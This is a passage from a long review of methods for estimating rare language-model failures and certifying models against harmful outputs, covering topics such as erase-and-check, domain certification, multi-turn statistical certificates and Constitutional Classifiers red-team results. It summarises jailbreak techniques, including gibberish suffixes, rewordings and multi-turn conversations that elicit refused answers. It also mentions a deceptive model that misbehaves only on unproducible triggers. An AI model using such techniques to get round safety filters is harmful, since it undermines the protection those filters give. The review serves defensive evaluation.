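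*Activation extrapolation* estimates how often a network fails from its activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for an input that fails. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations just before the output for each input. It splits each record into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the failure needs an unusual first part and an unusual remainder, each with a frequency of one in 10,000. The original records will contain six or seven of each, but almost certainly no input that has both. The artificial records will contain about 43 such pairs, which gives the right rate of one in 100 million. The method goes wrong if the two parts are not independent.

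Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. A simpler method, which fits a Gaussian curve to the gap between the scores, barely improved on guessing the same number every time.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless see more promise in methods that do not need a failing input. Their example is SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, so importance sampling would fail on a model that computes this function. Treating the output as random immediately gives the correct rate for the chosen output, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

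Their ranking also depends on a correction that would be unavailable in practice, because it requires the true probabilities that the methods are meant to estimate. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which made the error measure infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the contest without this correction and added a new method. It builds on *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

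1. Draw a population of random cases and score each one by how close it comes to failure.
2. Choose a threshold that a fixed share of the cases passes, such as one tenth. Discard the others and replace them with copies of the cases that passed.
3. Move each copy at random, rejecting any move that would take it back below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches the point of failure.

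The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares of cases that pass each round. If a tenth pass in each of nine rounds, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion.

Researchers had already used this method on image classifiers, where small random moves are easy. Text does not allow small moves, so Parulekar and Liu apply them to the activations just before the output. They draw the starting population from a smooth distribution fitted to the activations of real inputs.

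On the benchmark from Wu and Hilton, importance sampling often found no failure for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Estimates from multilevel splitting were closest to the truth on average but varied more. Multilevel splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on all three models when an estimate ten times too high was penalized as much as one ten times too low. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

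For catastrophic failures, the second way of scoring is more relevant, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. By that standard, the newer method is not yet an improvement. It also needs more computation, and, as with latent adversarial training, the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu call the results diagnostic evidence, not a certificate.

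### Estimates without samples, and training on them

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center developed its first method that clearly outperformed sampling, though on networks much simpler than language models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights and Gaussian noise as input. The method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It extends the Gaussian approach described above by tracking higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, as well as means and correlations.

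For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was roughly 10 to 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same computation, measured by mean squared error. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples, its typical error was below 30% for events that occur about once in 570,000 samples, which a set of 5,700 would almost never contain. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

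An estimate like this could also be used to train a network. If it varies smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can lower the estimated failure rate without anyone seeing a failure. As Wu and Hilton explain, training on an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failing inputs. Estimates from activations don't rely on failing inputs, so training on them would be a new method.

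In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimate to train a network with layers of 8 units to imitate a random network with layers of 16. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimate became less accurate as training progressed, since its guarantees apply only to random weights.

Training against an estimate also risks teaching the network to exploit the estimate's errors. For example, Quadratic Logit Decomposition assumes that two parts of the activations are independent. Training could make them dependent in a way that lowers the estimate without changing the true failure rate.

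### Rare answers to the same prompt

So far the randomness has been in the input. Chat models usually also choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each and had another model judge the answers. The table shows how many of the requests received a harmful answer.

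| Model | Single most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To measure these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a vector that pushes it towards complying. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and applied importance sampling, so a harmful answer that was a thousand times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counted as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a rate of about one in 10,000.

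The researchers then had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without any attempt at a jailbreak. The rewording often changed the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording. The lower rate is far too small to check with 10,000 samples, but samples from the riskiest rewordings confirmed the high rates.

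The method requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

The failure rate for one wording of a prompt reveals little about the rate for another, so developers also need to know how bad the worst prompt will be among all those that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues predict this from a small sample of prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), using extreme-value statistics, which deals with the largest values in a sample.

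Jones and colleagues first measure each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score tends to fall in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to higher scores.

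Suppose one prompt in 100 has a score above −2.0 and one in 1,000 has a score above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.5 to the highest score one should expect:

| Number of prompts | Expected highest score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would have seen none with more than about a 1% chance of producing the harmful answer, but could predict that one of the first 100,000 users would have roughly a 20% chance of getting it.

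Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using prompts about dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time.

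The forecast assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as the sample, and that the sample already contains the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the second assumption matters. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test with a million prompts will probably include none of them, so the line fitted to the test scores will not account for them, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred.

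They also found this problem with toxic prompts from real users, when forecasting the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

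They train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They use the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, and the forecast's error is the loss. To keep the model from becoming predictably dangerous, they apply each input's gradient only when it would lower that input's risk.

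In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. A gentler version on the toxic prompts typically cut the squared error by a factor of about three for one small model. But the model can only learn from rare kinds of input that appear somewhere in the large set, so the training gives no assurance about attacks nobody has thought of.

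### Which inputs the estimates cover

Each of these methods gives a failure rate for a particular source of inputs, and the sources are mostly far from what an attacker would send:

| Method | Assumed inputs | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling and activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Texts with independently chosen tokens | Transformer with four layers |
| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | The same texts, through a fitted distribution of activations | Transformer with four layers |
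| Cumulants, for rare events (Wu and colleagues) | Gaussian noise | Untrained network with four hidden layers |
| Importance sampling of answers (Angell and colleagues) | One fixed prompt | Phi-4 |
| Extreme-value forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts from the same source as the test sample | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Methods that work on full-sized chat models therefore still depend on sampling the models' answers or measuring the probability of harmful ones, while methods that could in principle detect a failure nobody has triggered have worked only on very small or untrained networks.

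The Alignment Research Center suggests two ways to make the assumed inputs more realistic. Designers could add enough noise to ordinary inputs that the distribution includes some catastrophic ones, although most of those would be unlike anything a user would write. Alternatively, they could treat a team of attackers as a random process that produces inputs. Even if the team has found no failure, its process may have a small probability of finding one, and designers could estimate and reduce that probability.

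The second idea suits targeted guarantees better, because it measures the risk from people who are trying to cause the most severe failures. But it covers only attackers whose methods resemble the team's. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a deceptive model might misbehave only on an input that the team could never have produced, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will solve.

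## Can a language model be certified against harmful outputs?

Unlike these estimates, a certificate can cover every prompt in a stated set. But the small balls used for images are a poor choice of set for text because they do not match how attackers change it.

### Why small changes are the wrong limit for text

Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. A model should answer "How do I poison rats?" and refuse "How do I poison people?", so its answer should not stay the same under every one-word change.

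An attacker can also add a lot of text without changing the request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make explosives has no reason to hide the alteration. In their example, the attacker appends the words "hilt thou ordinary the our tly". An automated attack from 2023 got GPT-3.5 to comply with up to 84% of harmful requests by adding 20 tokens of such gibberish to requests that average only about 16 tokens.

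Some researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to text and measured the size of an attack by the number of tokens it changes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes randomly chosen tokens from many copies of a prompt and combines the results. The combined result is stable if most copies contain none of the attacker's tokens. If each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens, about 73% of copies exclude every changed token when the attacker changes 3, but only about 10% do when the attacker changes 20. On Llama 3, the defence cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, but the proof covers only a limited number of changed tokens.

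*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates how weak a smoothed defence can become within a given distance of a prompt. It uses the word "sure" in the model's output as a proxy for harm, but a harmful answer may not contain that word. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis of smoothed defences.

### Certifying only the harmful prompts

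Kumar and colleagues dropped the requirement that the answer stay stable. Their method, *erase-and-check*, guarantees only that an attacker cannot disguise a harmful prompt by adding tokens to it. It uses a safety filter, a separate program that labels a text harmful or safe. Against an attacker who adds up to d tokens at the end, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
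3. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags the harmful prompt P, and the attacker submits P with 6 extra tokens. After the sixth erasure, the remaining text is exactly P, so the filter flags it and the method blocks the prompt, regardless of which tokens the attacker chose or how the attacker found them.

The filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts is therefore a lower limit on the method's accuracy on altered ones, so designers can compute the certificate without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used prompts from AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model prompted to act as the filter, detected 92% of the 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test prompts. The certified shares are also 92% and 100%, for every value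 of d.

A majority vote like the one in randomized smoothing could not achieve this. If the attacker adds 20 tokens, 20 of the versions still contain some of them, so a vote needs the filter to flag more than 20 others. Those others are P itself and P with tokens missing, and a 16-token prompt yields too few of them. Kumar and colleagues prove that a vote can certify at most d/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check can certify d because its guarantee covers only harmful prompts, so one flagged version is enough.

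### The number of checks

The attacker may also put the extra tokens elsewhere. If they form one block at an unknown position, the method must try erasing every block of up to d tokens. If they can be scattered, it must try every set of up to d tokens. For a submitted prompt of 23 tokens, of which the attacker may have inserted up to 3 anywhere, the number of checks is:

1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048

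The terms count the ways to erase zero, one, two and three tokens. The same prompt needs only 4 checks if the extra tokens must be at the end, and 67 if they form one block.

The number of checks grows very quickly with d. With up to 6 scattered tokens, the 23-token prompt needs 145,499 checks. If an attacker scatters 20 tokens through a 20-token request, the method needs about 620 billion checks. In the tests, DistilBERT took an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to 2 scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to 4 and 28.11 seconds for up to 6. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens this way.

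The paper also tests faster versions that check only some of the erasures and so lose the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of them caught more than 90% of prompts with attack suffixes of up to 20 tokens. That sample would include the exact original prompt only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged the prompt with part of the suffix still attached. But the attacks targeted the filter alone, and an attacker who knew about the random erasures might do better.

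### Harmless prompts and reworded ones

Like the one-sided certificates for spam and malware, this one does not cover harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because nobody would alter a harmless prompt to get it refused. However, someone might plant text in a web page to make an assistant refuse to read it.

False alarms on unaltered prompts are a bigger concern, because each check is another chance for a mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless fragment in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, 2,048 checks would block 87% of harmless prompts. In practice the mistakes overlap heavily, and Kumar and colleagues reduced them by training DistilBERT on fragments of harmless prompts. When up to 20 tokens were erased from the end, the method passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

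These prompts were easy, since ChatGPT had written them as examples of safe requests, such as one about the life of Marie Curie. Some false alarms are unavoidable. If the filter flags "How do I build a bomb", the method must also block "How do I build a bomb shelter", because it is guaranteed to catch the first prompt even when any short ending is added.

The proof covers a harmful prompt with added text only if the filter recognises the original prompt. DistilBERT's perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5% on similar ones. An attacker can also reword the request, disguise it as fiction or spread it over several messages. These changes create a new harmful prompt rather than adding to an old one, so the certificate applies only if the filter recognises the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself to future work.

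### Bounding unwanted answers to every prompt

Another approach restricts what the model can write. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions. They want a limit on the probability that it produces a given answer outside that domain, and the limit must hold for every possible prompt.

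The VALID method adds a small *guide* model trained from scratch on text from the domain. Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model generates answer y to prompt x, and G(y) the probability that the guide generates y without a prompt. Let N be the length of y in tokens.

1. Draw an answer y from the main model.
2. Return it if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] is at most k·N, where k is a number that the designers choose.
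3. Otherwise draw again. After T failures, decline to answer.

The bound follows in three steps. In any one round, the main model proposes y with probability L(y|x). If the rule rejects y, the user never receives it. If the rule accepts y, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). So the chance of returning y in one round is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), and over T rounds:

probability of answering y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y), for every prompt x.

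The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no wording can raise the limit.

When k = 4 and T = 1, the threshold for a 20-token answer is 80. In this example, the main model gives each answer an average probability of 1/2 per token. The guide might give a medical answer 1/8 per token. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the main model's probability for the whole answer to the guide's is then 40, which is below the threshold, so the user receives the answer. The guide might give advice on tax fraud 1/1,024 per token. The logarithm is then 180, so the rule rejects the answer. The bound on the probability of that answer is 2⁸⁰ · 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶.

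A jailbreak normally makes a forbidden answer more likely, but this rule rejects a forbidden answer that the main model is likely to write. To get the answer accepted, an attacker must find a prompt that makes the main model unlikely enough to write it.

### What the bound costs and what it leaves out

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, computer science news and Shakespeare. They set k so that the rule rejected 10% of in-domain texts. The bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the out-of-domain texts in all three tests.

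The main model in the medical test was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The guide had 184 million, so running it added little computation. The next table gives the score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, when a correct answer counts only if the rule also accepts it.

| Largest allowed probability for any forbidden text in the test set | Score |
|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
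| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The inequality is proven, and it requires no judge of harm while the system runs. But it limits the probability of each answer separately, and harmful advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. Over the roughly 315 million requests such a system handles in a year, any single forbidden text would appear less than once on average, but a thousand of them could together appear about 300 times.

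Adding up the limits for all forbidden answers would solve this, but Emde and colleagues consider the sum intractable, partly because nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely. The sum would also be hard to make small. In the example with 20-token answers, it equals 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times the guide's probability of writing a forbidden answer of that length. The researchers therefore check the limit on a finite collection of out-of-domain texts. In the medical test, these texts were off-topic but harmless answers to general knowledge questions, for instance about geography.

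"Out of domain" is also a poor substitute for "harmful". A medical answer that gives a dangerously wrong dose is still in domain, and the guide may assign it as high a probability as the correct answer. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the guide often cannot distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so the method can keep a model from discussing other topics but probably cannot align it.

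The guide also makes errors because it does not see the prompt, so it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one with the same wording. "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot to a question about filing returns, but the same chatbot might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Short answers also get weaker limits. With the same probabilities per token, a forbidden answer of 5 tokens has a limit of about 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻³⁶.

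The method suits a narrow chatbot much better than a general assistant. A general assistant's domain includes chemistry, biology and computer security. A guide that has learned enough about these subjects to accept useful answers might also accept dangerous ones.

### Certifying the risk of a conversation

Researchers have mostly used statistical certificates for general assistants. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines a probability distribution over whole conversations and bounds the chance that a conversation drawn from it produces a catastrophic reply.

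They started from 68 harmful requests, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, language models wrote questions that were related to it but less harmful, and the researchers kept 100. They linked questions that were similar in meaning without being near-duplicates, then drew conversations of five questions in four ways:

- Pick questions at random, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak text in front of it.
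- Follow the links from question to question and stop anywhere.
- Follow the links, but finish on a question close to the harmful request.
- Adapt to the model, by favouring questions closer to the harmful request after an answer and questions further from it after a refusal.

For each request and each way of drawing, they held 50 conversations with the model and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply revealed the harmful information. They calculated a 95% confidence interval from the number of conversations that revealed it, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for a count of independent successes and failures. The table shows the median lower and upper limits across requests.

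| Model | Weapons, random with jailbreaks | Weapons, adaptive | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
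| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |

Three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon, which makes Nova Premier. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's low figures largely to built-in guardrails that block potentially unsafe content.

The high lower limits are the most informative results, because they show that a model fails often on conversations that are easy to generate. Asking the same questions one at a time would have missed many of these failures. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cases. Models often refused a question when it was asked alone but answered it among other questions, even unrelated ones. Earlier turns also made it clearer what the user wanted.

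### Why a low limit is not a worst-case guarantee

The upper limits are much less reassuring. Even if none of the 50 conversations goes wrong, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%, which is the best result any model could achieve in the test.

An attacker could succeed even if the rate were very low. There are about 9 billion ordered sequences of five different questions from a set of 100. If all were equally likely, a limit of 7.1% would allow about 640 million of them to end in catastrophe, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker can also write a question that is not among the 100. The table gives medians, so the limits for about half of the requests are at least as high.

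Wang and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee. They think the space of possible conversations is so large that a catastrophic one can be found for any language model, so no model could be certified free of them, and such a certificate could not be used to rank models. But a catastrophic failure is, by definition, unacceptable even in one conversation in a thousand, so their certificates are more useful for showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

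The intervals account for sampling error but are calculated as if GPT-4o's verdicts were always correct. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the certified limit for even a perfectly safe model will not fall below about 1%, however many samples are taken. People can recheck the flagged conversations, but they are unlikely to recheck all the others. If the judge always misses one kind of disguised answer, that risk will count as zero in the certificate.

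### Newer statistical certificates

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such certificates, so that researchers can change the distribution without rebuilding the test. The researchers used it to encode the linked-question conversations and new tests. Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, gave unsafe driving advice with at least 90% probability in scenes of right turns in the rain.

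Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed models, because proofs about a network's internals do not scale and companies keep model weights private. This claim is too strong in general, since erase-and-check and VALID both provide proofs that cover every prompt in their range. The claim is more plausible for broad properties such as "never helps with a weapon", which neither method can express.

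Guarantees for individual replies weaken over a long conversation. If a certificate guarantees a safe reply with 99% probability at each turn, multiplying the guarantees over 50 turns leaves only about 60%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a method intended to give a tighter limit by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how the margin of safety changes between turns. In experiments on six models, the observed safety was higher than the certified limits.

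*BEAVER* (2025) computes definite limits on the probability of a bad answer to each prompt instead of sampling the model's answers, so only the choice of prompts is random. In its privacy test, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a model together with the guardrail that checks its output. It measures the harm rate on a calibration set and uses it to calculate an upper limit on the harm rate, which holds at a chosen confidence level. A better guardrail can lower the measured rate. But as with ordinary testing, the limit depends on the number of examples, correct labels and calibration prompts that resemble the prompts the model receives in use.

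### Can a certificate do without a judge of harm?

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares several models so that harm doesn't have to be defined. Suppose a developer has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
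3. If no answer passes in R rounds, decline to answer.

The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of its probabilities under all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest of these probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over the s safest models. Summing over all harmful answers and all R rounds shows that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This guarantee holds for each prompt and for any definition of harm, and unlike the domain certificate, it covers all harmful answers together.

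For example, suppose one of three models has a 1% chance of writing code with a hidden vulnerability, while the other two each have a one in 100 million chance. With s = 2 and R = 10, the combined system's risk is at most one in 10 million.

The method works best against planted faults, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models. It is weaker against jailbreaks, because one jailbreak often works on many models, and a limit of R times a high risk gives no protection. The system also often declines to answer when safe models word their answers so differently that no answer gets a similar probability from all of them. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never declines and excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for a task.

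Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on a model's risk relative to that of the safest models. To state the risk as a number, a developer must still measure how often those safest models cause harm, using a judge to decide which outputs are harmful.

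## How well do safeguards limited to the gravest misuse work in practice?

Companies release general-purpose chatbots without a formal guarantee against harmful answers. They guard their most capable models with filters and judge those filters by how much work it takes to defeat them. The strongest filters target only a few kinds of misuse, mainly those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks.

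### Why companies single out a few harms

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two forms of the same language model, sets out two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but was much less sure of this than for earlier models.

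Strict filters also inconvenience fewer people when a type of misuse resembles few legitimate uses. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, suggests that such misuse may be easier to defend against without blocking useful work.

Companies also narrow the kind of attack they try to stop. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's first filters of this type in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They reason that a non-expert trying to build a weapon needs detailed and reliable answers to nearly every question along the way, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. They therefore focus on *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. This aim is weaker than ruling out every catastrophic failure, because the filters can let through an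 occasional harmful answer and still count as a success.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Redwood's contractors wrote their attacks by hand, which left the injury filter with few examples to learn from. Sharma and colleagues had language models write most of the training data:

1. People write a *constitution*, a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with buying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry.
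2. A model without safety training writes questions and answers on each subject.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and another model invents new attacks based on known ones.
4. Two smaller jobs go to two separate filters, which train on the results together with a large stock of harmless text.

The input filter checks the user's prompt. The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. When a company wants to forbid something new, it can change the constitution, generate fresh examples and retrain the filters.

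The permitted subjects matter as much as the forbidden ones, because they are how the filters learn what not to block. But a constitution is written in ordinary language, so only testing can show how well the filters follow it.

### The 2025 results came from two different systems

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and a grading program compared each answer with those of an unguarded model.

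The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) trying to bypass the prototype's safeguards. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of the unguarded model. When the researchers required full detail and combined each participant's reports, the best participant answered six of the ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

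The researchers then trained smaller filters with a longer list of permitted subjects, this time for chemical weapons alone. In automatic tests, attacks that the filters had not seen in training succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from 86%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, though the rise was larger for questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

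The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was far too cautious to release, and the practical system had been tested only against prepared attacks. The prototype's resistance is weak evidence about the practical system because it may have depended on that caution, just as the low failure rate of Redwood's filter depended on a very strict threshold.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part of the defence contributed, using a sample of prompts from the attack on the prototype. A model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and a model with it did so 14% of the time. An input filter cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5%. The filters therefore provided almost all of the protection, at least on prompts that people wrote with the filters in mind.

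To estimate what this means for a real attacker, the researchers treated making a weapon as a series of steps and assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the rate their best participant achieved. An attacker who needed ten detailed answers would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But this calculation treats the steps as independent, and finding a method that works on one question makes success on the next more likely. The researchers offer the model only as an illustration.

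### The 2026 redesign

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system to be stronger and use less compute. The old output filter checked the answer without the question, although the meaning of an answer such as "twice a day, with water" depends on what the user asked. The new *exchange filter* checks the question and answer together.

Checking all traffic with a capable filter takes more computation, so the researchers added a first stage that uses little computation to screen everything and sends only suspicious traffic to the capable filter. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable there.

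In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. For one openly available model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate filter would need about 8 billion.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text raises a difficulty. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless sentence and only one goes on to say something dangerous. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training pulls the score for the shared sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the loss at token t the weight

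w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, while one confident false alarm in a harmless answer is expensive.

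If the probe's score is high enough, a larger filter also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The next table compares four systems. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it elicited answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Added computation, relative to the older pair | High-risk jailbreaks found | Of these, answered all eight | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
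|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 13 | 4 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 | 1 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8% | 5 | 0 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and filter | 3.5% | 1 | 0 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The safeguards have clearly become cheaper and more convenient. In 2025, the older pair added about 23% to the cost of running a model, while the newest version adds less than 1%. When Anthropic ran the newest version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, it refused one ordinary request in 2,000.

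The evidence that the newest version is harder to defeat is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found their one high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four such jailbreaks on average, and one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between rounds, and the systems guarded different models. Based on the table, the newest version appears to be at least as hard to defeat as the old one, and probably harder.

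### How narrow is a narrow safeguard?

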